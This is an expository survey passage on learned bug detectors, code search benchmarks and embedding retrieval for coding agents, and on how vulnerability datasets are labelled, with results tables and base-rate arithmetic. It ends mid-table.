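Adding program relations to a Transformer raised its repair score by almost nine points. GREAT only slightly outscored the recurrent sandwich, and its lead disappears once longer functions are included, but it had fewer parameters (7.9 million against 12.6 million). The recurrent network is a stronger version of Vasic and colleagues' model, yet it scored 44.4%, while they had reported 65.7%. Hellendoorn and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having removed duplicates. Random guessing would score 50% in the first column, where even the best model misjudged more than one function in six.

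### From inserted bugs to real ones

All the results in that table are for bugs that a script inserted. The earliest evidence on real bugs comes from Allamanis and colleagues, who manually checked some of their graph network's alarms. They ranked the places in RavenDB and in Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, where the network most confidently disagreed with the programmer, and reviewed a sample from the top 500. They found three bugs in each project, including one that could crash Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. This shows that the method can find bugs in well-tested software, but they did not report the sample size, so the number of alarms a developer would have to read for each bug is unknown.

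Vasic and colleagues collected 4,592 cases from company code in which a programmer had changed a single variable use, a likely sign of a fixed misuse, along with 41,672 other functions from the same files. Their model located 21.9% of these bugs and repaired 15.8%, compared with 71.0% and 65.7% of inserted bugs. It classified only 67.3% of the other functions as correct. That is about 13,600 false alarms for 727 repaired bugs, or almost 19 per repair.

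Hellendoorn and colleagues found a similar drop on 161 real bugs from GitHub, each paired with its fixed version. GREAT located and repaired 36.7% of them, less than half its score on inserted bugs. The recurrent sandwich had the highest precision, but it reached only 28.6% even though half the functions in the test were buggy.

To get a larger set, Allamanis and colleagues (2021) searched the repositories of all 285,000 packages in the Python Package Index, a public library of Python software, for small bug fixes and filtered the results by hand. The set, PyPIBugs, has 2,374 real bugs, of which 53.8% are variable misuse. The rest are mistakes such as a wrong comparison operator or two swapped arguments.

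The study's own detector, BugLab, came from an attempt to make inserted bugs harder to find. One network, the selector, chose which bugs to insert, and another, the detector, had to find them. Training rewarded the selector for bugs that the detector missed. This helped somewhat, as a graph-based detector located 31.3% of real bugs of all kinds after training against the selector and 27.0% after training on random bugs. But the selector's difficult bugs weren't necessarily realistic, and some weren't bugs at all, such as a swap between two variables that referred to the same object.

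For variable misuse alone, the best version of the graph-based detector located 84.9% of inserted bugs and 35.3% of real ones. When it was given the location, it chose the right variable for 88.4% of inserted bugs and 70.5% of real ones, so finding real bugs was harder for it than repairing them.

Allamanis and colleagues then ran the detector on popular Python packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 were real bugs. Most of the false warnings concerned constants, such as the number of times to retry a network request, for which several values would work.

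### Why rare bugs produce so many false alarms

A balanced test set hides how rare bugs are. Let p be the share of functions that are faulty, r the share of faulty functions that a detector flags, and f the share of correct functions that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Vasic and colleagues' model flagged 15.5% of correct functions, and its overall accuracy of 82.4% implies that it flagged 80.3% of faulty ones. On a test set with 1,000 functions of each kind, it would give 803 correct alarms and 155 false ones, a precision of 84%. Now run the same model on 100,000 functions of which one in a thousand is faulty:

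- Faulty functions flagged: 80.3% of 100, or about 80.
- Correct functions flagged: 15.5% of 99,900, or about 15,500.

The same model's precision drops to 0.5%, so a developer would read nearly 200 alarms to find each faulty function. For half the alarms to be right at the same recall, the model could flag only about 0.08% of correct functions. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the model catches real bugs as often as inserted ones.

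The same arithmetic weakens an early claim for the graph network. Allamanis and colleagues reported that it could catch 73% of misuses at a false positive rate of 10%, a level they described as acceptable in industry. But that rate means one false alarm, on average, for every ten correct variable uses, and many ordinary functions contain more than ten. Developers who complain about false positives usually mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which is a different measure.

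He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated the effect of bugs being rare from the effect of training on unrealistic bugs. They trained CuBERT, a Transformer pre-trained on code, to detect variable misuse in a balanced dataset with inserted bugs, and it scored almost perfectly on a test set of the same kind. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they then added many correct functions, so that bugs were rare, precision fell to 3%. They call this difference between the data a model is trained on and the data people use it on a distribution shift.

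### Training on real bugs

The obvious remedy is to train on real bugs in realistic proportions, but there are too few of them. He and colleagues found that a detector trained only on their real data flagged nothing at all. They therefore trained in two phases. The first used about 147,000 functions with inserted bugs and as many intact ones, and the second used 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. They tested on different projects, with 336 real bugs among 61,539 correct functions:

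| Training for variable misuse | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only, balanced | 3.43% | 35.42% |
| Real bugs only, among many correct functions | 0% | 0% |
| Both datasets mixed into one phase | 5.66% | 24.11% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs among many correct functions | 35.59% | 6.25% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among many correct functions | 64.79% | 13.69% |

The detector trained only on inserted bugs raised about 3,470 alarms, of which 119 were correct. The one trained in both phases with real bugs raised 71, of which 46 were correct. It missed 290 of the 336 bugs, but a developer might read its alarms. The detectors in the last two rows were trained on the same proportion of faulty functions, so comparing them isolates the effect of real bugs.

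They also changed the network. A location pointer has to decide at once whether there is a bug and where it is, and He and colleagues split off the yes-or-no question into a separate output. Without this change, precision was 49.45%. They weighted the loss for the yes-or-no answer as well, so that easy cases would count for less:

loss = −(1 − p)² log p

Here p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. At p = 0.99 the usual loss shrinks ten-thousandfold, so thousands of obviously correct functions can't outweigh a few hard ones. In practice this made little difference, since precision without it was 64.18%.

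The detector also performed well outside the test set. He et al. ran it on the latest versions of 1,118 other GitHub repositories, where it raised 427 warnings about variable misuse. They inspected 100 of these and found 50 bugs, ten lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. For BugLab, only 19 of 1,000 warnings had been bugs, though those warnings covered several kinds of bug.

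Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, used far more real examples. They pre-trained a Transformer on up to 100 inserted bugs per function and then fine-tuned it on 33,000 real fixes from public Python projects. They tested it on the 2,028 PyPIBugs bugs that a change to one token repairs and whose code was still available:

| Training | All real bugs located | Real variable misuse located | Inserted bugs located | Correct functions flagged |
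|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 30.92% | 31.88% | 84.49% | 33.41% |
| Real fixes only | 16.07% | 9.04% | 8.58% | 19.32% |
| Inserted bugs, then real fixes | 44.23% | 42.62% | 75.95% | 29.53% |

Fine-tuning improved the detector on real bugs and made it worse on inserted ones. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that the detector lost patterns, possibly spurious ones, that help find inserted bugs but not real ones. If they are right, any high score on Py150-Great partly measures how well a model recognizes patterns left by the script that inserted the bugs. The results also show that a higher score on inserted bugs doesn't always come with a higher score on real ones.

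A model that flags 29.53% of correct functions would still raise about 29,500 false alarms in the scenario of 100,000 functions. The rate may be this high because Richter and Wehrheim, unlike He and colleagues, showed the model faulty and correct functions equally often during fine-tuning.

Another approach is to insert more realistic bugs. In *Learning Realistic Mutations*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) used a language model to choose the replacement token. The resulting bugs resembled real ones more closely than random swaps did, and detectors trained on them performed better in experiments on Java, JavaScript and Python.

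People find the task difficult too. Richter, Haltermann and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Bug Detectors Comparable to Software Developers on Variable Misuse Bugs?*, compared over 100 developers with two neural detectors. The developers' majority vote did only slightly better than the detectors, although one detector raised more false alarms.

### What a type checker already catches

The C# compiler rejects variables of the wrong type, so the original task left them out. Python has no such check built in, and a random swap can put a true-or-false variable where the code needs a list. A type checker, a separate tool that works out what kind of value each variable holds, can catch this error without training.

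Chen, Hernández López and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Types*, ran the type checker pytype on the standard datasets. It caught 19.56% of the inserted bugs in Py150-Great and 14.89% of those in He and colleagues' training set, but only 4.95% of real bugs. Most of the bugs it caught were simple, such as using a variable that might not have been given a value yet. Programmers probably fix many of these before they commit their code, which would explain why they are rarer among real bugs.

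Python programmers can also write type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds. Chen and colleagues added them by hand to 200 functions with real bugs. With the annotations, pytype caught 15% of the bugs, and another checker, mypy, caught 18%.

They also trained five neural detectors on Py150-Great and tested them on inserted and real bugs. An alarm counted as right only if it gave the correct location:

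| Detector | Inserted: precision | Inserted: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated graph network | 86.38% | 80.89% | 10.51% | 17.47% |
| GREAT | 84.80% | 89.68% | 9.86% | 26.59% |
| CodeBERT | 93.40% | 91.67% | 27.91% | 32.29% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.00% | 92.19% | 30.80% | 32.71% |
| UniXcoder | 94.07% | 93.58% | 31.71% | 34.54% |

Pre-training on large amounts of code clearly helps the last three, but all five lose most of their performance on real bugs. The test with real bugs had roughly 16 correct functions for each faulty one, so precision would be even lower in ordinary code, where faulty functions are rarer.

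Type errors explain only a little of the gap. When Chen and colleagues removed the bugs that pytype could catch, UniXcoder's recall fell from 93.58% to 92.79% on inserted bugs and from 34.54% to 33.32% on real ones. Removing the bugs pytype could catch from the training data slightly raised recall on the remaining bugs and usually lowered precision.

Running a type checker before the neural detector is more useful. In the annotated code, mypy raised UniXcoder's recall from 41.62% to 50.54% and its precision from 76.24% to 77.05%. In code without annotations, pytype found a few more bugs but increased the pre-trained detectors' false alarms.

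### Language models on bugs of every kind

All these detectors are small networks trained for a narrow set of bugs. Recent evaluations of general language models tend to cover a broader range. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tests four language models on finding faulty statements in two collections of bugs. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (2025) uses C++ code, including samples from the encryption library OpenSSL, and Python bugs from packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Neither tests variable misuse separately, so their results don't show how a language model would compare with GREAT or with He and colleagues' detector. A direct comparison would have to run the language model on the same real bugs, mixed with the same large number of correct functions. Even then, the model may have seen the fixes in training, since they have been public for years.

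## Code search: matching a question to a piece of code

Researchers train code search models, like variable misuse models, on easy-to-obtain substitutes for real examples, and the models do much better on the substitutes than on real ones. In code search, the comment above a function substitutes for a question typed into a search box.

### CodeSearchNet: two million comments and 99 real questions

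To build CodeSearchNet, Husain and colleagues collected functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby from GitHub projects that at least one other project uses. They found 6.5 million functions, of which 2.3 million had a comment. To make the comments look more like search queries, they kept only the first paragraph of each. They also removed very short comments, functions of fewer than three lines, test functions and near duplicates, which left about two million pairs. In the main test, a model gets the comment of one function and has to rank that function above 999 others.

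CodeSearchNet also has a small test with 99 real queries, which Husain and colleagues took from Bing searches that often led people to click on code and from a set of Stack Overflow questions. They used several neural models and the keyword search engine ElasticSearch to find ten functions for each query in each language. Volunteers who knew the language rated these functions from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match), giving 4,026 ratings in all.

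The volunteers often disagreed. When several people rated the same pair, their agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some queries were ambiguous. For example, whether a string is "a valid word" depends on what the program is for. Some proposed functions did the reverse of what the query asked, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string".

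### Scoring a ranked list

The usual score for code search is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For each query, one takes the position of the first right answer in the results and divides 1 by it, or counts 0 if the answer isn't there. MRR is the average over all queries:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q), summed over the queries q in the set Q

Suppose a model puts the right function first for one query and fourth for another, and doesn't find it for a third. Then

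MRR = (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.417

MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. Moving the right answer from first place to second lowers a query's score as much as moving it from second place off the list entirely.

Two other measures allow for several right answers:

- **Recall at k** is the share of all the right answers that appear in the first k results.
- **NDCG** (normalized discounted cumulative gain) adds up the ratings of the results, each divided by log₂(rank + 1) so that lower results count for less, and divides the total by what a perfect ordering would get.

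If the only right answer is in fourth place, NDCG is 1/log₂ 5 ≈ 0.43, while the reciprocal rank is 0.25. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results. Many papers report these scores multiplied by 100.

### Two tests with the same name

Researchers use "code search" for two different tests. One is the ranking test above. In the other, the model is given one query and one function and predicts yes or no, whether they match. Feng and colleagues used this yes-or-no form to fine-tune CodeBERT. Half of their examples were true pairs, and in the other half they replaced the comment or the function with a random one. They then reported CodeBERT's scores on the ranking test.

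The yes/no test is much easier, partly because a random function is usually about something else entirely. A model can reject a matrix multiplication as the answer to "read JSON data" without knowing much about code. The larger reason is that right answers are rare in a large collection, just as bugs are in real code. Take a model that accepts 99% of right pairs and rejects 99% of random wrong ones. On balanced pairs it is 99% accurate. Now give it one query and 1,000 functions, of which one is right:

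- It accepts the right function, almost certainly.
- It also accepts about 1% of the 999 wrong ones, or ten functions.

If a model accepts eleven functions as matches for a question, only one of them correct, and can't tell them apart, the correct one is equally likely to be at any rank from 1 to 11, and the average reciprocal rank is about 0.27. With 19,210 functions to search, a model that accepts 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 192 of them, and the average would drop to 0.03. Real models rank the functions they accept, so they do better than this, but a model can be 99% accurate on pairs and still give poor search results.

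A ranking score means little unless the reader knows how many functions were searched. In *Improving Code Search with Hard Negative Sampling Based on Fine-tuning* (2023), the CodeSearchNet test for Python has 43,827 functions to search, compared with 1,000 in the original version of the test.

A yes/no test can also be hard if the wrong pairs are hard. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) included a yes/no test called WebQueryTest in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of tests for code models. They took real web queries, used a neural model to find the two most similar functions for each, and asked 13 Python developers whether the functions answered the queries. About 60% of the functions did not. CodeBERT, fine-tuned with random wrong pairs, was right 47.8% of the time, which is worse than always answering no. RoBERTa, a similar network pre-trained on ordinary text, scored 40.34%, the same as always answering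 yes. Both had learned to recognize whether a function was on the query's topic, which is little help in WebQueryTest because nearly every pair is on topic.

### How CodeBERT works

CodeBERT is a Transformer with 125 million parameters. Feng and colleagues gave it RoBERTa's design and started from RoBERTa's trained parameters. In pre-training, its input is a comment and a function in one sequence, with a special token in front and another between the two.

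In the network's first training task, filling in hidden tokens, the loss is the sum of −log p over the hidden positions, where p is the probability the network gives the original token. Because the hidden tokens can be in either the comment or the code, the network can use each to predict the other.

In the second training task, detecting substituted tokens, two simple models, one for text and one for code, generate the substitutes by predicting a token from its neighbours. If the code model replaces `src` with `dst` in `dst[i] = src[i];`, CodeBERT has to detect an error very like a variable misuse. This task doesn't need comments, so Feng and colleagues could also use the millions of functions that had none.

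They then fine-tuned CodeBERT and several other models on code search. The table shows MRR against 999 wrong functions, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | MRR |
|---|---|
| Bag of words (averages or pools word embeddings, ignoring order) | 0.518 |
| Transformer-style network, no pre-training | 0.563 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained on ordinary text | 0.697 |
| RoBERTa, then pre-trained on code without comments | 0.726 |
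| CodeBERT, hidden tokens only | 0.755 |
| CodeBERT, both exercises | 0.760 |

Pre-training on ordinary text accounts for most of the gain. That makes sense if the task is largely matching English words, since programmers build names out of them. The second exercise adds only half a point.

### Scoring a pair together or apart

In the experiment above, CodeBERT read the query and the function together, so its representation of each query word could depend on every token of the code. A small final layer then turned the state of the first token into a probability that the two match. The drawback is that the network can't process the functions before the query arrives, so searching a million functions takes a million runs for each query.

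The alternative is to embed the query and the function separately. A network E computes the two embeddings, and the score is their dot product:

score(q, c) = E(q) · E(c)

A search tool can compute E(c) for every function in advance and store the results, which form an embedding index. When a query arrives, the network runs once, and finding the functions with the highest dot products is quick. Husain and colleagues trained their models in this way, and Feng and colleagues tried it with CodeBERT. Both used the same loss for a batch of N pairs:

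L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(E(cᵢ) · E(qᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(E(cⱼ) · E(qᵢ)) ]

This is a softmax over all the functions in the batch, so training pulls each query towards its own function and pushes it away from the others. With it, CodeBERT's MRR was only slightly lower, at 0.687 instead of 0.693 on Ruby and 0.837 instead of 0.840 on Go.

Many search systems combine two models. Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026) explain in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* that a fast embedding model picks a short list, and a slower model, called a reranker, reads each candidate together with the query. The reranker can't recover anything that the embedding model missed.

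Building the index also takes time. On one workstation, Venuta and colleagues measured 105 kilobytes of code per second for CodeBERT and 9 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent embedding model with 8 billion parameters. At 9 kilobytes per second, indexing a gigabyte of code takes about 31 hours. But the slower model was far better at using a Java solution to a programming problem to find other solutions to the same problem. In one collection, 98% of its top results were correct, compared with 5% for CodeBERT.

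### Why a comment is not a query

Comments usually share the code's vocabulary, which a person searching for the function may not know. Husain and colleagues' two tests show how much this matters. They trained all their neural models on comments and tested them on both comments and the 99 real queries:

| Model | Comments as queries (MRR) | Real queries, whole collection (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.617 | 0.340 |
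| Convolutional network | 0.621 | 0.165 |
| Recurrent network | 0.426 | 0.046 |
| Transformer-style network | 0.701 | 0.240 |
| ElasticSearch (keywords) | – | 0.205 |

The Transformer-style network was best on comments, but the bag of words, the simplest model, was best on real queries. Keyword search with ElasticSearch beat two of the four neural models. Husain and colleagues suspect that keyword matching is essential to search and that comments are a poor substitute for queries in training. The NDCG figures treat unrated functions as irrelevant, which penalizes a model for finding good answers that the volunteers never saw. When only rated functions count, ElasticSearch beats just the recurrent network, but the bag of words still comes first.

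The 99 real queries were enough to test a model, but too few to train one. *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) provides a much larger set. The researchers took queries containing "python" from Bing's logs and used over 100 keywords, such as "difference" and "tutorial", to remove those that weren't looking for code. For each remaining query, a CodeBERT-based model found the most similar Python function in CodeSearchNet. More than 100 people judged the pairs, with at least three judging each one. The final set has 20,604 labelled pairs, with 6,267 different functions.

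Under their rules, the judges marked a function as right if it did more than the query asked for, and as wrong if it did half or less of what the query asked for. For example, a function that only reads a file is a wrong answer to "read write in the same file python".

CoSQA is used for both kinds of test. In the ranking test, a model searches all 6,267 functions for each of 500 queries. CodeBERT trained on comments had an MRR of 51.3, and adding CoSQA to its training raised this to 54.4. Treating every other function in the batch as a wrong answer helped more, and together with small changes to the wording of queries it raised MRR to 64.7. Training on CoSQA also raised CodeBERT's accuracy on WebQueryTest from 47.8% to 52.9%, and the extra wrong answers raised it to 63.4%, slightly higher than always answering no would score.

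Functions in CoSQA keep their comments, so a model can match the query to the comment without reading the code. Huang and colleagues tested this by hiding parts of each function in training and testing:

| Parts of the function that the model sees | MRR |
|---|---|
| Header, comment and body | 64.7 |
| Header and body | 58.5 |
| Comment only | 52.9 |
| Body only | 43.4 |
| Header only | 42.7 |

The comment alone was more useful than the whole body, and the header, which is little more than the names of the function and its parameters, was almost as useful as the body. Researchers have also deleted single tokens from CodeBERT's input to see which ones it relies on.

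Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, cite an estimate that about 51% of CoSQA's pairs are mismatched when judged by what the code does, and found problems in roughly 60% of the 80 test pairs they inspected. CoSQA also gives each query only one right answer, although several functions may do the job. *CoSQA+* (2024) keeps the queries, finds the 20 most similar functions for each, and labels the matches using language-model agents that run tests.

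### What happens without the names

Lu and colleagues replaced every function and variable name in the Python part of CodeSearchNet with a placeholder. For example, `copy_first(dst, src, n)` would become `func(arg0, arg1, arg2)`. The program still does the same thing, but a model can no longer match the word "copy" in a query to `copy_first`. RoBERTa's MRR fell from 0.809 to 0.419, and CodeBERT's from 0.869 to 0.507.

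The AdvTest test set combines the new names with a larger collection. For each query, a model has to search all 19,210 test functions, embedding queries and functions separately. CodeBERT scored 0.272 and RoBERTa 0.183.

Lu and colleagues renamed only the validation and test functions, so the models had trained on code with ordinary names. Some of the drop in scores therefore comes from distribution shift, and the drop doesn't prove that the models learned only names. A person would also find the renamed code harder to search. Still, the scores show that the high results on CodeSearchNet depended heavily on names. AdvTest is still used, for example in *One Model, Many Skills* (2026).

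*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers C and C++, with 1,245 functions from 45 GitHub projects, and includes only code that compiles. Language models wrote the queries and were told not to use any names from the code. Computer science students rated a sample of these queries at least as highly as descriptions by experienced engineers, without knowing which were which.

Besides the original code, CLARC has versions of each function with neutral names such as `func_a` and `var_b`, with random names, and compiled to assembly or WebAssembly, low-level languages that keep almost none of the names. The best models did very well on the original code. OASIS, a code embedding model, had an NDCG of 89.1 on functions that use only standard libraries, compared with 10.5 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. All the neural models did much worse on renamed code, and worse still on compiled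 code. Fine-tuning improved some models' scores, but the gap between original and renamed code remained.

BM25 scores low partly because the test's queries were deliberately written without the names that keyword search relies on. Real queries may well contain some of those names.

### From descriptions to working code

The tests so far define a right answer as a function that someone paired with the query. Xue and colleagues instead run the code. Their benchmark, CoREB, uses 342 programming-contest problems. They changed the names, story and examples in each problem so that models couldn't rely on having seen it before. Two language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, and 1,065 of the 3,414 solutions passed every test. Those count as right answers, and a failed solution to the same problem lowers a model's score if it ranks above a correct one.

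The benchmark covers finding code from a description, finding a description from code, and finding the same solution in another language. These are NDCG@10 scores for four of the eleven embedding models:

| Model | Description to code | Code to description | Code to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.434 | 0.813 | 0.698 |
| C2LLM-7B | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.659 |
| C2LLM-0.5B | 0.430 | 0.753 | 0.656 |
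| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.328 | 0.660 | 0.320 |

The small version of C2LLM, a model trained specifically for code, has half a billion parameters and easily beat the general-purpose Qwen3 model, which is 16 times larger. When the query was a short string of keywords, every model's score fell close to zero. Xue and colleagues consider such queries the closest to what developers type, but a language model wrote them, and a few keywords may not be enough to pick out one contest problem among many similar ones.

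Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *EXECRETRIEVAL*, tested whether embedding models can tell correct code from almost identical code with a bug. Each of their 939 Python tasks has a description, a correct function, and up to four versions of that function, each with one small error. For `copy_first`, a faulty version might use `i <= n` instead of `i < n`, so that the loop copies one character too many. A language model wrote the functions and tests, and Kapoor and Khan checked that each correct function passed all its tests and each faulty version failed at least one.

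The best of the 24 search systems, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a correct function in its top ten for every query, but ranked one first for only 33.1% of queries. Picking one of the five versions at random would be right 20% of the time. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, at least one faulty version outscored the correct one in 78.4% of queries, compared with 80% for a random order. These models reliably find the right group of functions but barely distinguish the correct version from the faulty ones. This isn't surprising, since each function is reduced to a single list of numbers and the faulty versions differ from the correct one by only a token or two.

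Few real projects contain four broken copies of every function, and Kapoor and Khan say that their figures apply only when the collection contains near copies. A later stage can also run the tests, but a programmer who pastes in the first result doesn't get that check.

### From descriptions to bug reports

A bug report usually describes a symptom and may not resemble the code that causes it. CORE-Bench compares searches that start from such reports with ordinary code search. Zhang and colleagues arranged it in three levels:

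- **Level 1** uses existing search tests, including CodeSearchNet and CoSQA.
- **Level 2** has 5,061 bug reports, feature requests and other changes from 632 projects. A model has to find the pieces of code that the developers changed, about ten per request, in the project as it was before the change.
- **Level 3** asks for the wider context needed to make the change, such as tests and helper functions, with about 41 right answers per request.

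For one request to the web framework Django, the developers changed a single piece of code, and level 3 lists 58 pieces that help explain it.

The table shows NDCG@10, with recall at 100 in brackets:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 66.9 (94.7) | 17.0 (45.5) | 32.6 (40.2) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 (96.9) | 20.3 (48.0) | 34.4 (41.5) |
| SweRankEmbed-Large, trained to locate issues | 45.4 (79.1) | 22.4 (52.1) | 34.4 (42.4) |
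| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fine-tuned on other projects' changes | 63.0 (92.5) | 32.8 (66.4) | 50.2 (61.4) |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B finds nearly all the right answers at level 1 within its first hundred results, but fewer than half at level 2. The higher NDCG at level 3 doesn't mean level 3 is easier, because having 41 right answers gives the model more chances to get one into the top ten.

Fine-tuning helped a lot at level 2. Zhang and colleagues trained on pull requests (proposed changes to a project), using the description as the query and the changed code as the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's NDCG rose from 20.3 to 32.8 at level 2, though it fell from 71.7 to 63.0 at level 1. After the same training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 26.5 at level 2, higher than the larger model scored before fine-tuning. So part of the problem was that the models had trained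 on the wrong kind of question, as was also the case with CodeSearchNet.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the requests as shorter messages, like the ones people send to a coding assistant. This lowered Qwen3-Embedding-8B's NDCG at level 2 from 20.3 to 17.2. They suggest that rewriting can remove details that help find the right code, such as error messages and names.

The two recent benchmarks rank models differently. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is close to the top at level 1 of CORE-Bench and second to last in CoREB. One possible reason is that level 1 reuses public datasets that may have been in the models' training data. Xue and colleagues criticize older benchmarks for this problem and rewrote their own test problems to avoid it.

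### Do coding agents need an embedding index?

Many coding agents don't use embeddings much. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent mostly explore a project with ordinary commands like `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches text.

Agents have good reasons to use text search. It needs no preparation, whereas an index has to be updated as the code changes. Bug reports often contain an exact error message, file name or function name, which a text search finds everywhere it occurs. Husain and colleagues noted early on that keyword search handles such rare terms well and that neural models struggle with them. An agent can also recover from a poor search by trying another word, which embedding models can't do in the benchmarks above. And a text search can return nothing, which is useful information, while an index always returns the nearest functions,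 however poorly they match.

An index can help because the searcher often doesn't know the right word. An agent looking for code that reads JSON data may have to guess "deserialize", or search for "JSON" and read through the results. Every failed attempt uses time and tokens. The agent can also miss the right file without knowing it.

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, provide some evidence on both sides. They collected 345 situations, from 25 projects, in which an agent needs to find particular files. For example, the agent may have the output of a failed test and need the file that caused the failure, or have a reviewer's comment and need other files relevant to it. They tested keyword search, embedding models and RepoMap, which maps a project from its structure and the names in it, without embeddings.

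The best approach depended on the measure and the task. Qwen3-Embedding-4B had the highest MRR, and the 8-billion-parameter version had the highest recall at 20. RepoMap was best at fitting the right files into 8,000 tokens, which matters because an agent can read only a limited amount at once.

Qin and Xie also examined how agents handled 287 of these situations. One agent, built on an OpenAI model, opened none of the right files in 35.2% of cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed them all in 27.2% to 29.3%. When the agents found a right file, they typically did so within two or three steps. The failures of interactive search leave room for an index to help.

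In a small trial with 45 cases, Qin and Xie gave an agent some files to start with. It selected the right files more accurately and explored less when the starting files came from a search system than when they were random wrong files. Random wrong files are an easy baseline to beat, and the trial didn't compare the search system with an agent that started by running `grep`. Qin and Xie don't claim that finding better files leads to more fixed bugs, because their benchmark doesn't run the resulting code.

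The results also support the worry about indexes that always return something. In 50 cases, the cause of the reported problem was outside the project, such as in another library, so the right response was to return no files. Setting a minimum similarity score did not help the search systems recognize these cases.

CORE-Bench may slightly favour text search at level 3. To identify useful context, Zhang and colleagues let an agent attempt each task, recorded the files it opened with commands such as `grep` and `cat`, and had language models judge which were relevant. Useful code that the agent never came across is missing from the right answers, so an embedding model gets no credit for finding it.

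The evidence favours using both methods. An agent needs an index least inside a single project, where it can search for exact names and follow them from file to file, though a list of likely files at the start could save it some steps. An index matters more when the collection is too large to explore or its vocabulary is unfamiliar. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher looking for software to analyse observations from the Kepler space telescope. A keyword search may miss the right tool if its developers described it as an "exoplanet transit photometry pipeline". But embeddings don't remove the problem. In the paper's tests on scientific software, MRR@10 ranged from 0.18 to 0.87 depending on the field and the search method.

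## Vulnerability datasets and the errors in their labels

A person can usually tell whether a function answers a search query by reading both, but judging whether it has a security flaw takes much longer. Two researchers needed more than 150 hours to check 300 functions for Risse and colleagues, and at that rate a dataset of 350,000 functions would take about 175,000 hours. Dataset builders therefore look for faster ways to label functions. They generate flawed code with a script, run a bug finder over existing code, or collect the commits in which projects fixed their own security flaws.

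### Flaws written by a script

The Juliet Test Suite is a set of synthetic programs with deliberate flaws, made to test static analysers, which look for bugs in code without running it. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. They found no wrong labels in the Juliet sample, as expected, since its flaws were planted on purpose.

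Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos (2018), in *Towards security defect prediction with AI*, considered Juliet too small and too complex for training a network. They wrote s-bAbI, a script that generates any number of short C programs, all with the same kind of flaw, a write past the end of an array. These lines come from one of them:

```c
char entity_7[50];
int entity_9;
entity_9 = 75;
entity_7[entity_9] = 'S';
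```

The script labels the last line unsafe because the array has 50 places and the index is 75. In other programs the index depends on a loop, an `if` statement or a random number. If a random number is involved, the script labels the write safe only when every possible value leads to a safe write. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) used the script to make almost 475,000 functions, half of them vulnerable.

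These labels are provably right, but the programs are far simpler than real code, each a single function with a handful of statement types. Sestili and colleagues concluded that the network they trained on such programs overfits to them and doesn't easily generalize to real code.

### Labels from a bug finder

The Draper dataset contains real code labelled automatically by three static analysers, Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, with certain kinds of alert treated as vulnerabilities. A flaw that all three analysers miss is labelled "safe". A network trained on these labels learns to imitate the analysers, including their mistakes. Sestili and colleagues tested Clang and Cppcheck, among other analysers, on s-bAbI, and found that both missed many of the flaws.

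*D2A* (2021) tried to filter out false alarms from the analyser Infer by comparing its alerts before and after each commit to a project. If an alert disappeared after a commit, D2A treated it as a real flaw that the commit had fixed. But an alert can also disappear because someone rewrote or deleted the code, and the method misses any flaw that Infer doesn't detect. Croft and colleagues judged 71% of the D2A labels they checked to be wrong.

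### Labels from security fixes

Most of the widely used datasets rely on people having found and fixed the flaws already. Publicly known flaws get an entry in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details, often with a link to the commit that fixed the flaw. A dataset builder can then label functions in four steps:

1. Find the commits that fixed security flaws.
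2. Label the old version of every function that such a commit changed "vulnerable".
3. Label the new version "safe".
4. Label the other functions in the same files "safe".

BigVul and CVEfixes start from CVE entries. For *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected commits from two security issue trackers, run by Snyk and Red Hat. Developers discussing a flaw may link to the commit that introduced it as well as the one that fixed it, so Chen and colleagues dropped links from comments containing phrases such as "first included" and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

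Devign searched commit messages for security-related keywords, and three security researchers then spent about 600 hours voting on which commits fixed a vulnerability. They didn't judge functions individually, so every function in an approved commit got the same label.

Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul dataset uses a stricter second step, labeling a function vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function or the CVE entry points to it.

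| Dataset | Functions | Labelled vulnerable | Language | Source of the labels |
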